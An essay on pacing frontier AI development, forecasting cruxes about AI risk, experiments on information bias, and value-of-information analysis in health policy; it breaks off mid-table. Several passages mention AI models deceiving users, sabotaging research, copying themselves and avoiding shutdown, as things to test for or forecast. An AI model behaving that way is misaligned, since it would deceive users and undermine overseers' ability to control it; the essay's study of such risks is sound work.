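At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed several delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to steer safely. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve future models, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

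The developer's example gives a rough test of these intervals if each period lasts a year. Waiting a year loses an average of 7 points of benefits, and a test that always catches harmful systems prevents an average of 9 points of damage. A shorter wait loses proportionately less, so a test can catch fewer harmful systems and still be worthwhile.

| Interval | What people could study | Share of harmful systems they would have to catch and stop |
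|---|---|---|
| 14 days before research use | The finished model | 3% |
| Six weeks before training | Existing models and safeguards | 9% |
| 60 to 90 days before research use | The finished model, with time to repeat tests | 13% to 19% |

These percentages depend on invented payoffs, but they show how little a short wait needs to reveal to be worthwhile. They also apply only if somebody acts on the result. If Anthropic would use the model on day 15 whatever the tests found, the wait would stop nothing and have no value as a source of information.

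Two weeks is long enough to test whether a finished model deceives its users or sabotages research, and a bad result could keep it out of capabilities research for longer. But the commitment that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* specifies only the 14 days, not a test or a result that would extend them. The training delay comes before the new model exists, so it can only show whether current models and safeguards are good enough to justify starting. A serious failure in either would be a reason to postpone training beyond January.

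The proposed law comes closer to passing the test. A qualified agency could extend the 60 to 90 days substantially, and the government could block a model's internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The proposal leaves open which findings would justify either step. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade the company.

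These delays have purposes besides learning about a particular model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. A delay's value for that purpose depends on how much later dangerous AI arrives.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
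| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |

These medians come from the AI Futures Project. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the first is slightly too low. The training delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

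Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had spoken of gaining an extra year or two. A limit on computing power would come closer to that, since Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15% cap on the computing power used for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would gain about a year. However, a wait that hardly changes the date of superintelligence also has little downside, and evaluators still get the full 14 or 60 days with the new model. The small estimates are a strong objection to using these waits to gain time for safety research, but not to using them to test each model before it helps build the next.

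### Too slow or not slow enough

Some critics oppose any slowdown. When the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call in September, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Others think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver should stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small.

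Lifland disagrees about how long learning takes. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, nobody will gain that knowledge in 90 days, although tests might still show that a particular model is dangerous. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

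Lifland thinks a slowdown that long would need China's agreement, because the American lead is much too short. The risk that a rival releases first can cancel the advantage of waiting. Suppose a rival's similar system would take all the benefits if it was safe and do the same damage as the developer's if it was not. A 12.5% chance that the rival releases it while the developer in the example waits lowers the value of waiting from 7 points to 5, the same as releasing now. Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. A better estimate of that lead could therefore change how long an American developer should be willing to wait on its own.

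## Asking forecasters which questions would change their minds

Anyone who waits for evidence about AI needs some idea of which evidence could change their mind. In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters which events would change their estimates of the danger from AI, and by how much.

### From interviews to questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, about the risk that AI causes extinction before 2100. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewer then asked for similar events at later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram of possible events in which each branch ends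 in an updated probability of extinction.

The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites.

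### How the score works

McCaslin and colleagues score a question by how much its answer would reduce a forecaster's entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest when *p* is one half. If an event has probability *c*, and the forecaster's probability of extinction would become *p*₁ if it happened and *p*₀ if it did not, the score is

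$$\frac{H(p)-\left[c\,H(p_1)+(1-c)\,H(p_0)\right]}{H(p)}.$$

The numerator is the mutual information between the event and extinction. Dividing it by the current entropy of the extinction forecast gives a share of the maximum, so a question whose answer settled whether extinction will happen would score 100%. Without that division, sceptics' scores would all look tiny, because a forecast of 0.1% has only about a seventieth of the entropy of a forecast of 25%.

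Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise their estimate to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. The entropy of their forecast is 0.469 bits now. It would be 0.881 if the event happened and 0.286 if it did not, for a probability-weighted average of 0.405. Learning whether the event happens therefore removes 0.064 bits on average, and the question's score is that reduction as a share of the current entropy, 13.6%.

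### A high score can be worth nothing

The institute calls this measure "value of information", but the formula contains no actions or payoffs. It gives the expected value of sample information (EVSI) only for someone whose sole decision is which probability to report and whose payoff is the logarithmic score.

Suppose instead that the person in the example is deciding whether to take a precaution that would certainly prevent the catastrophe. They would lose 100 points in the catastrophe and 20 points by taking the precaution, so the threshold probability is 20%.

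| Threshold probability | Choice without the answer | Value of the answer | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Pay | 0 | 1.8 |
| 7% | Pay | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 10% | Either | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 20% | Do not pay | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 40% | Do not pay | 0 | 6.0 |

The score is 13.6% in every row, but the answer is worth between 0% and 44% of the EVPI, depending on the threshold. A person with a threshold of 2% pays whether their estimate rises to 30% or falls to 5%, and a person with a threshold of 40% pays in neither case. The answer is useful only if the threshold is between 5% and 30%.

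### Which questions scored best

Nine of the 13 new questions in the final comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). The new questions that resolve later were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Eleven experts also rated some of the questions. Their average estimate of the extinction risk was about 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters.

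| Question | Superforecasters' average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
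| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts conclude by 2030 that cheap, extinction-level pathogens will be feasible | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Popular question: OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | 0.3% | Not asked |
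| Popular question: AI matches graduate students in an exam before 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Superforecasters tended to learn most from questions about concrete harm, and experts from questions about alignment and advanced capabilities. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would become more worried, but the superforecasters would on average become less worried, perhaps because they would infer that there was probably no AGI at all.

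The ninefold advantage comes from the superforecasters' ratings alone. Experts rated only two of the popular questions, and ranked the one about the exam third out of 13. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this Metaculus question would reveal little about AI's effects in the world.

### How fragile the rankings are

One forecaster accounts for most of the superforecasters' high score on the question about people being shut out of services. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of the forecaster's total extinction risk therefore came from worlds in which the event happened, and their score for the question was 25%. Without that rating, the average score would be about 0.5%, and the new questions' advantage for 2030 would fall from about nine times to about six times.

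Two months earlier, in the quick round, the question had scored 1.8% based on the same forecaster's answers. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' scores in the two rounds was 0.03. For the later questions it was 0.99, but probably in large part because of one very high score from the same forecaster in both rounds. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in the main survey. The method may well produce better questions than the forecasting sites do, but we can't tell from these ratings which of the new questions is best.

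Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Forecasters' first answers often made extinction *and* the event more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised a different problem. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot from AI as without one, although a warning might frighten governments into reducing the risk. The experts may have been judging what the event would reveal about AI as well as what it would cause. A government choosing its response would need to separate what the event reveals from what it causes.

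### Two groups that barely moved

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's second study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. The researchers defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

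| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
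| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The earlier calculation about a $900 safety measure used the final estimates of 0.12% and 20%. These are far apart partly because Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people who disagreed strongly. Events outside the project also contributed to the small convergence during it. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

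The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after AI surpasses people at most work, and much less about whether it will do so this century. Sceptics thought that killing everyone would be hard, that many things would have to go wrong for it to happen, and that people would probably respond in time. The concerned group thought that many things would have to go right to prevent it, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments not yet tested in practice. Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments in roughly the terms the other side would use.

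### A crux that would close about one point

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question. Participants then made forecasts for 33 of the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

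Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of that conclusion | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between Yael and Blake is 22.7 points. If METR reached that conclusion, the gap would widen to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Otherwise, it would narrow to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasters' probabilities that METR will reach the conclusion into a single figure of 22%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than today.

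The institute's formal measure is the value of discrimination, which is the expected fall in disagreement:

$$D_{\text{now}}-\left[w\,D_{\text{yes}}+(1-w)\,D_{\text{no}}\right].$$

*w* is the combined chance of the event. *D* is the sum of what each person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. For Blake and Yael, *D* falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, apparently by reducing the gap in points by the same percentage.

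Yael would not expect the gap to shrink, because her possible estimates average out to her current one and Blake's barely change. By Blake's probabilities, the gap would shrink by 1.8 points, because he thinks it more likely than she does that METR will find nothing and she will become less worried. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the event is.

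The same mechanism can make a question divisive. Concerned participants would lower their estimates sharply if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, while the median sceptic would not react. But sceptics think the researchers are very unlikely to do this, and if they don't, the concerned participants become slightly more worried. The question is therefore expected to widen the gap between the two groups. It was also the concerned group's most informative question about the years to 2030. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. A funder can learn from answers like these whom people trust, but not what evidence would change the minds of those trusted people.

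### Why early evidence is unlikely to settle the dispute

If METR found those abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at about 25%. If METR did not find them, the concerned group's median would fall only to about 23%.

Persuading sceptics about near-term capabilities would not narrow the disagreement much either. The median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If a sceptic accepted the 25% but still thought the risk would be 1% after the finding and 0.1% otherwise, their overall estimate would be 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. That is about three times their original estimate, but still far from the concerned participants' 20%.

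Several answers together could have a larger effect. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about every combination of four high-scoring questions, two for 2030 and two for 2050, while Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations. On average, the superforecasters would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 10.7 if all four bad events happened and by 0.3 if none did. Applied to the survey's average estimate of 0.94%, this gives a range of about 0.3% to 10%, so evidence could eventually bring some sceptics close to the concerned group. But two of the four questions might not be resolved until 2050.

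The wording of a crux can create further disputes. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary could not tell whether avoiding shutdown meant restarting from another copy or breaking into secure computers, which would be much harder. Some concerned participants said a positive finding from METR would reassure them, because it would mean the evaluations were working.

### Disagreeing about risk and agreeing about policy

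A government may not need the two sides to agree, since the $900 measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth its cost on either side's estimates. One sceptic made a similar point about a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, saying that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'."

The METR question matters more for the measure that removes only a hundredth of the risk, which has a threshold of 0.9%. If a legislature accepts the median sceptic's figures and can wait until 2030 to decide, there is a 1% chance that the finding will raise its risk estimate to 1%, which would make the measure worth $100 per person more than it costs. The answer is therefore worth about $1 per person, or more than $300 million for the United States. It is worth nothing to a legislature that accepts the concerned group's figures, because that legislature would adopt the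 measure whether its estimate was 23% or 25%. Yet the question's median score was higher for the concerned group, at 1.35%, than for the sceptics, at 0.9%.

Some questions had no effect on the median participant's estimate in either group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. A finance ministry could still find a forecast of that growth very useful.

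### Whether people update as they predicted

These calculations assume that people know how they will react to future evidence. McCaslin and colleagues suggest testing this by surveying the participants again as the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Some forecasters have already changed their estimates by more than their answers implied. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%, while five others did not change theirs. The superforecasters had said that most of the 2030 events would raise their estimates by no more than half. McCaslin and colleagues think that recent events, or working through the scenarios, may have caused the two increases.

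Track records have not settled which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which preceded both studies, had 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

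The shared tendency to underestimate progress may affect the scores. A question scores poorly if forecasters think the event is very unlikely, however much it would alarm them. If sceptics have underestimated how soon AI will show dangerous abilities, they are more likely to change their minds by 2030 than their forecasts imply.

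## Experiments on why people seek information they cannot use

Even a question that forecasters rate highly is worth nothing to someone who would do the same thing whatever the answer. People often want the answer anyway, a tendency that psychologists call information bias. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, studied it with diagnostic tests that could not change a patient's treatment. For example, a scan cannot change the treatment if the doctor would operate whatever it showed.

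In *Paying for confidence*, Eliaz and Schotter (2010) cite medical studies suggesting that doctors order too many tests, but note that doctors may do so for many reasons. Experiments can separate some of these reasons.

### Paying to wait for news

In 1954 the statistician Jimmy Savage described a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republicans or the Democrats won the next election. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found that people often violate the principle, and they called the violation the disjunction effect.

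In one of Tversky and Shafir's problems, students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap five-day holiday in Hawaii, decline it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for two days. According to *Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought* (2008), 54% bought the holiday when they knew they had passed and 57% when they knew they had failed, but only 32% when they did not know the result. Eliaz and Schotter say that a majority of those who did not know chose to delay. Tversky and Shafir suggested that students who had passed could see the holiday as a reward and those who had failed could see it as a consolation, but those who did not know their result had no clear reason to go.

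The percentages are consistent with a more sensible explanation. Because they come from different groups of students, as few as 11% might have wanted the holiday whether they passed or failed. The other 89% might have wanted it only as a reward or only as a consolation, and for them the exam result would have been worth $5. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, reduced this problem by also having some people answer every version. Among 890 people recruited online, they found the original effect again, slightly stronger than before, and the results were very similar for those who answered every version.

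Ziano and colleagues could not reproduce Tversky and Shafir's other main result, which concerned a gamble that could win $200 or lose $100. *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017) recounts that originally 69% of students would play again after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 36% would when they did not know how the first round had ended. The replication found a much weaker effect that could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that people pay to wait for news is therefore stronger than the evidence that uncertainty alone stops them from acting.

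### Waiting for a fact changes its weight

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, chose unknown facts that would turn out to be either clearly good or clearly bad news. In their first problem, 82% of students said they would register for an interesting course if a less popular professor was teaching it. Those students should also want the course if an excellent professor taught it, so at most 18% had any use for knowing who would teach it. But when a second group could wait a day to find out, 56% waited.

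Everyone who waited then learned that the less popular professor would teach the course. They now knew what the first group had known, but nearly half of them decided against taking it. Bastardi and Shafir found the same pattern in other decisions, two of them with real money or goods at stake.

| Decision | Said yes when they knew the fact from the start | Waited for the fact | Said yes in the end, when waiting was possible |
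|---|---|---|---|
| Take a course with the less popular professor | 82% | 56% | 71% |
| Admit a student with a B average | 57% | 74% | 46% |
| Approve a mortgage despite a $5,000 unpaid debt | 29% | 75% | 56% |
| Buy a CD player despite a $90 repair bill | 91% | 69% | 55% |
| Enter a raffle to buy a tape player for $30 (real) | 57% | 32% | 23% |
| Accept $2 of another player's $10 (real) | 80% | 43% | 65% |

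The mortgage decision moved the other way because the news was good. The loan officers had waited to learn whether the debt was $5,000 or $25,000, and 72% of those who waited approved the loan after learning it was $5,000. When the alternative was $1,000, the same $5,000 debt was bad news, and only 29% of those who waited approved. When the question included no alternative amount, waiting made no significant difference. People seem to have reasoned that if a fact was worth waiting for, their choice should depend on whether the news was good or bad.

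The reason for waiting also affected what people chose. Bastardi and Shafir told another group that the shops were closed that day, so anyone who wanted to think about the CD player would have to wait until morning. About 70% waited, as before, and learned of the same repair bill, but this time most of them bought the player.

Two of the decisions were real, which makes the results harder to dismiss as careless questionnaire answers, but the raffle involved only 45 students. About a third of the fall in entries came from people who declined at once instead of waiting. Shafir's later work, as described by Princeton University, asked dialysis nurses to imagine a choice with higher stakes, whether to donate a kidney to a relative. Of those who first decided whether to be tested as a donor, 65% were willing to donate, compared with 44% of those who knew from the start that they were suitable.

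Bastardi and Shafir's students gave free information too much weight, as did the funder that panicked at a forecast of "short", but the students did not panic. A funder that had waited months for a forecast might feel obliged to act on it.

### Error, curiosity or reassurance

People lost nothing by waiting in most of these problems. The CD sale lasted all week, so a student could reasonably wait for the repair bill rather than work out what to do in each case. Eliaz and Schotter charged people for the information and designed their experiment to separate several explanations.

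Students in an experiment chose between two boxes, one of which held $20. A computer chose between two urns with equal probability, drew a ball marked A or B from the chosen urn, and put the money in the matching box. In one version, the first urn contained only A balls and the second contained 60 A balls and 40 B balls, so box A was the better choice whichever urn the computer had used. Students could pay 50 cents to learn which urn it was before choosing a box.

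Of 23 students, 18 agreed to pay. Eliaz and Schotter then asked a second group to say which box they would choose in each case before deciding whether to pay. A third group could pay only after choosing a box, when the answer could no longer affect anything.

| | Before choosing a box | After saying what they would choose in each case | After choosing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who paid | 78% | 52% | 5% |
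| Prediction if people pay by mistake | Pay | Do not pay | Do not pay |
| Prediction if people like information for its own sake | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Prediction if people want reassurance about a choice | Pay | Pay | Do not pay |

Reassurance is the explanation that best fits the results. All the students in the second group who paid had just said they would choose box A in either case, so they already knew that the answer would not change their choice. One student wrote afterwards that "what I bought was a sense of security, no matter how false".

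Taken at face value, the percentages suggest that about a third of the original buyers paid by mistake and stopped once they had thought the problem through. That estimate is very rough, because each group had just over 20 students and the fall from 78% to 52% was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). Eliaz and Schotter compared the first two groups in 14 versions of the problem and found a significant difference in only one. In all five versions with the lowest fee, however, fewer students paid in the second group than in the first.

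Students might also have paid because they assumed that the experimenters would not offer something useless. Eliaz and Schotter reply that such students would also have paid after choosing a box. This isn't entirely convincing, because only an offer made just before the choice suggests that the information will help with it.

The experiment doesn't completely rule out curiosity either. *The demand for and avoidance of information* cites it as evidence that people will pay to satisfy their curiosity, which the paper describes as a desire to answer specific questions that have caught their attention. Choosing a box might draw people's attention to the urns, and that attention might fade afterward. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a general liking for information than against this kind of curiosity.

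Two further experiments provide more evidence about the reassurance people want. In the first, which used three urns, 32 students could pay to learn whether the computer had used the best urn, the middle one or the worst one. In most versions, more students asked about the worst urn than about the best, and the reverse never happened. In the second, another 24 students faced the same choice 20 times. Half of them never paid, but the rest bought almost as often in the last five rounds (34 purchases) as in the first five (40), so practice did little to reduce their buying.

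### Looking competent and being prepared

People may also gather information so that others will think well of them. Martha Feldman and James March argued in 1981 that organisations gather it as a sign of competence. For example, a foundation might commission a study of AI timelines to show its trustees that it takes decisions carefully, even if it has already chosen its grants. The study could help staff who need the trustees' confidence, but it would have no EVSI for the grants.

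Bastardi and Shafir expected people to wait more often when they might have to justify a decision about someone else. About 75% waited in the admissions and mortgage problems, compared with 56% for the course and 69% for the CD player. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, because the problems differed in many other ways. A proper test would keep the decision the same and vary whether anyone else could see that the person had waited. People will also pay for useless information when no one else's interests are at stake, as Eliaz and Schotter's students did with their own money.

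Some information that looks useless can sensibly help people prepare for another decision. Bastardi and Shafir give the example of a rain forecast that wouldn't stop someone going fishing but might persuade them to take a coat. Someone who would buy the CD player anyway may want to know about the repair bill before planning the rest of the month's spending. Preparation can't explain the fees in the box experiment, where knowing the urn had no other use. It could explain much of the interest in AI forecasts, since a government that wouldn't change its safety rules after a forecast of short timelines might still change its plans for schools or power stations.

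None of these experiments involved AI forecasts, so applying them to AI timelines is an inference. Funders and governments have more at stake, more time and more advice than students choosing boxes. But they also face hard choices they may later have to defend, and a timelines forecast is obviously relevant to those choices even when it can't change them. The experiments suggest one reason AI forecasting might feel more useful than it is, as some people complain. They can't show how much of the demand for it comes from error, reassurance or a wish to look careful.

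### Writing the decisions down first

Before seeing a forecast, or paying for it, a reader can write down what they would do after each possible answer. If every line names the same action, the forecast has no value for that decision. The charitable funder, which starts with a credence of 0.4 in short timelines and builds capacity unless that credence passes 0.5, would write:

| Forecaster's accuracy | If the forecast is "short" | If the forecast is "long" | Worth buying? |
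|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Spend now | Build capacity | Yes, for less than 1.6 points |
| 60% | Either, since they are equally good | Build capacity | No |
| 55% | Build capacity | Build capacity | No |

Bastardi and Shafir's results suggest filling in each line as if the funder had known the answer all along. A "short" forecast from the 55% forecaster would leave the funder with a credence of 0.45, so the question is what it would do if its credence had always been 0.45. If it instead asks what it would do on hearing the long-awaited news that timelines are short, it may give the news too much weight and write "spend now".

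Writing the answers down may not remove the wish to pay, because half of Eliaz and Schotter's second group paid just after doing much the same thing. Almost nobody paid after actually choosing a box. A stricter test is therefore to make a provisional decision, imagine it is final, and ask whether the forecast still seems worth the money. If the wish to buy disappears, the reader should check whether the forecast could change the decision or would only reassure them.

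The test misses decisions nobody has thought of yet. A reader who wants a forecast for general preparation should try to name at least one other decision it might affect, and add a line for it. Following free forecasts may be worthwhile even if no such decision comes to mind, but general preparation alone is a weak reason to commission an expensive study.

The written answers are also useful after the forecast arrives. Bastardi and Shafir gave 34 people both versions of the CD problem, so participants could see what they would do if they knew about the repair bill from the start. More than half still waited for the news, but only one person then reversed an earlier decision to buy. If the funder wrote that it would build capacity after a "short" forecast, it should do so when that forecast comes, unless it has since learned something else.

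## What health agencies learned from using the method

Since the late 1990s, health economists have valued medical studies by the decisions those studies could change. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to offer. It can approve a new treatment, refuse it or ask for more research first. Fenwick, Steuten and Knies (2020) explain in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* that a wrong choice harms patients when the budget is fixed, because money spent on a treatment that does little cannot pay for another that would do more.

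### A price for health

An agency can weigh health against money only if it measures both in the same units. Health economists count health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. A treatment's net benefit is

$$\text{net benefit} = \lambda \times \text{QALYs} - \text{cost},$$

where *λ* is the most the agency will pay for one QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), NICE's standard range for new medicines rose in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000, the first increase ever. The government chose the new figures, and NICE considers it right that elected politicians decide how much a tax-funded service spends.

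Suppose a new treatment gives the average patient 0.1 more QALYs than the existing one and costs £1,500 more. At £20,000 per QALY, its extra net benefit is £2,000 − £1,500 = £500 per patient. Both estimates are uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.08 QALYs (worth £1,600) for the health gain and £1,200 for the extra cost. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the extra net benefit has a standard deviation of √(1,600² + 1,200²) = £2,000.

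### Why significance is the wrong test

These figures leave a 40% chance that the new treatment is worse value than the old one, so the difference is far from statistically significant. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that an agency should approve the treatment anyway, because adoption should depend on expected net benefit. The uncertainty matters to a separate decision about whether to pay for more research. An agency that refused the treatment until it passed a significance test would lose £500 per patient on average, or £25 million over 50,000 patients.

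Many doctors would find a 40% chance of error too high. *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation* contrasts their conservatism with decision theory, which treats a health service as risk-neutral because it can pool its risks over many independent projects. If the agency approved 100 treatments like this one, with independent errors, the chance of net harm overall would be about 0.6%. Pooling gives no such protection if the agency overestimates every treatment for the same reason.

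### What perfect information is worth

For a normally distributed net benefit with a positive mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*,

$$\text{EVPI} = \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)-\mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve and *Φ* is the area to its left. Here that gives 2,000 × 0.3867 − 500 × 0.4013, or about £573 per patient. The agency has a 40% chance of learning that the treatment is worse than the old one, and would then avoid an average loss of about £1,430. For 50,000 patients, perfect information is worth at most about £29 million.

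*Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients undergoing major gastrointestinal surgery* used the same approach for a real treatment, counting the patients who would benefit over five years. The number of patients can affect the value of further research more than the uncertainty does. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a systematic review from 2026, found only three such analyses. One, for an Irish decision about a leukaemia therapy for six children a year, put the EVPI for all the patients at about €314,000, which would probably not pay for a trial.

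The agreed price per QALY also affects the value of research. At £25,000, the treatment's expected net benefit doubles to £1,000 and the EVPI falls to about £515, because the decision is no longer so close. If the agency had narrowly refused a treatment, a higher price per QALY would bring the decision closer and could make research more valuable.

### Choosing the size of a trial

To decide what to study, the agency needs the EVPPI of each part as well as the EVPI. The same formula, with the standard deviation of each part alone, gives an EVPPI of about £419 per patient for the health gain and £270 for the cost. A clinical trial of the health gain therefore can't be worth more than about £21 million for 50,000 patients.

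Suppose that individual patients' outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 QALYs, worth £8,000, and that half of the *n* patients in the trial get each treatment. A trial of 100 patients would then contain as much information about the health gain as the agency already has. Before the trial, the standard deviation of the estimate that the agency will have after it is

$$s_n = 1{,}600\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+100}}.$$

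Replacing *σ* with *s*ₙ in the EVPI formula gives the EVSI. In the table, the trial costs £1 million plus £5,000 per patient, and the results arrive in time to help all 50,000 future patients.

| Patients in the trial | EVSI per future patient | EVSI for 50,000 | Cost of the trial | Expected net benefit of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £171 | £8.6m | £1.3m | £7.3m |
| 200 | £309 | £15.4m | £2.0m | £13.4m |
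| 475 | £364 | £18.2m | £3.4m | £14.8m |
| 800 | £385 | £19.2m | £5.0m | £14.2m |
| 1,600 | £401 | £20.1m | £9.0m | £11.1m |

The best trial has about 475 patients. Beyond that, another patient costs more than the extra information is worth.

Researchers usually choose a trial's size by asking how many patients they need for a good chance of a statistically significant result. An 80% chance of detecting a health gain worth £500, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 8,000 patients and cost £41 million, more than the value of perfect information. According to *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, published in 2026, researchers have typically used value-of-information analysis to supplement the conventional calculation.

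*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective, of 24 randomised controlled trial designs* (2025) simulated trials of an online programme that helps people keep weight off, varying their size, the length of follow-up and the rules for who could take part.

### Approving now or waiting for the trial

If the health service treats 10,000 patients a year for five years, a trial that takes two years can help only the last 30,000. The agency also has to decide how to treat the first 20,000. It should normally approve the treatment at once and run the trial at the same time, but approval can make a trial impossible, since patients may not volunteer for a study that could deny them a treatment they can already get.

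| Total net benefit, after paying for a 475-patient trial | Results after one year | Results after two years |
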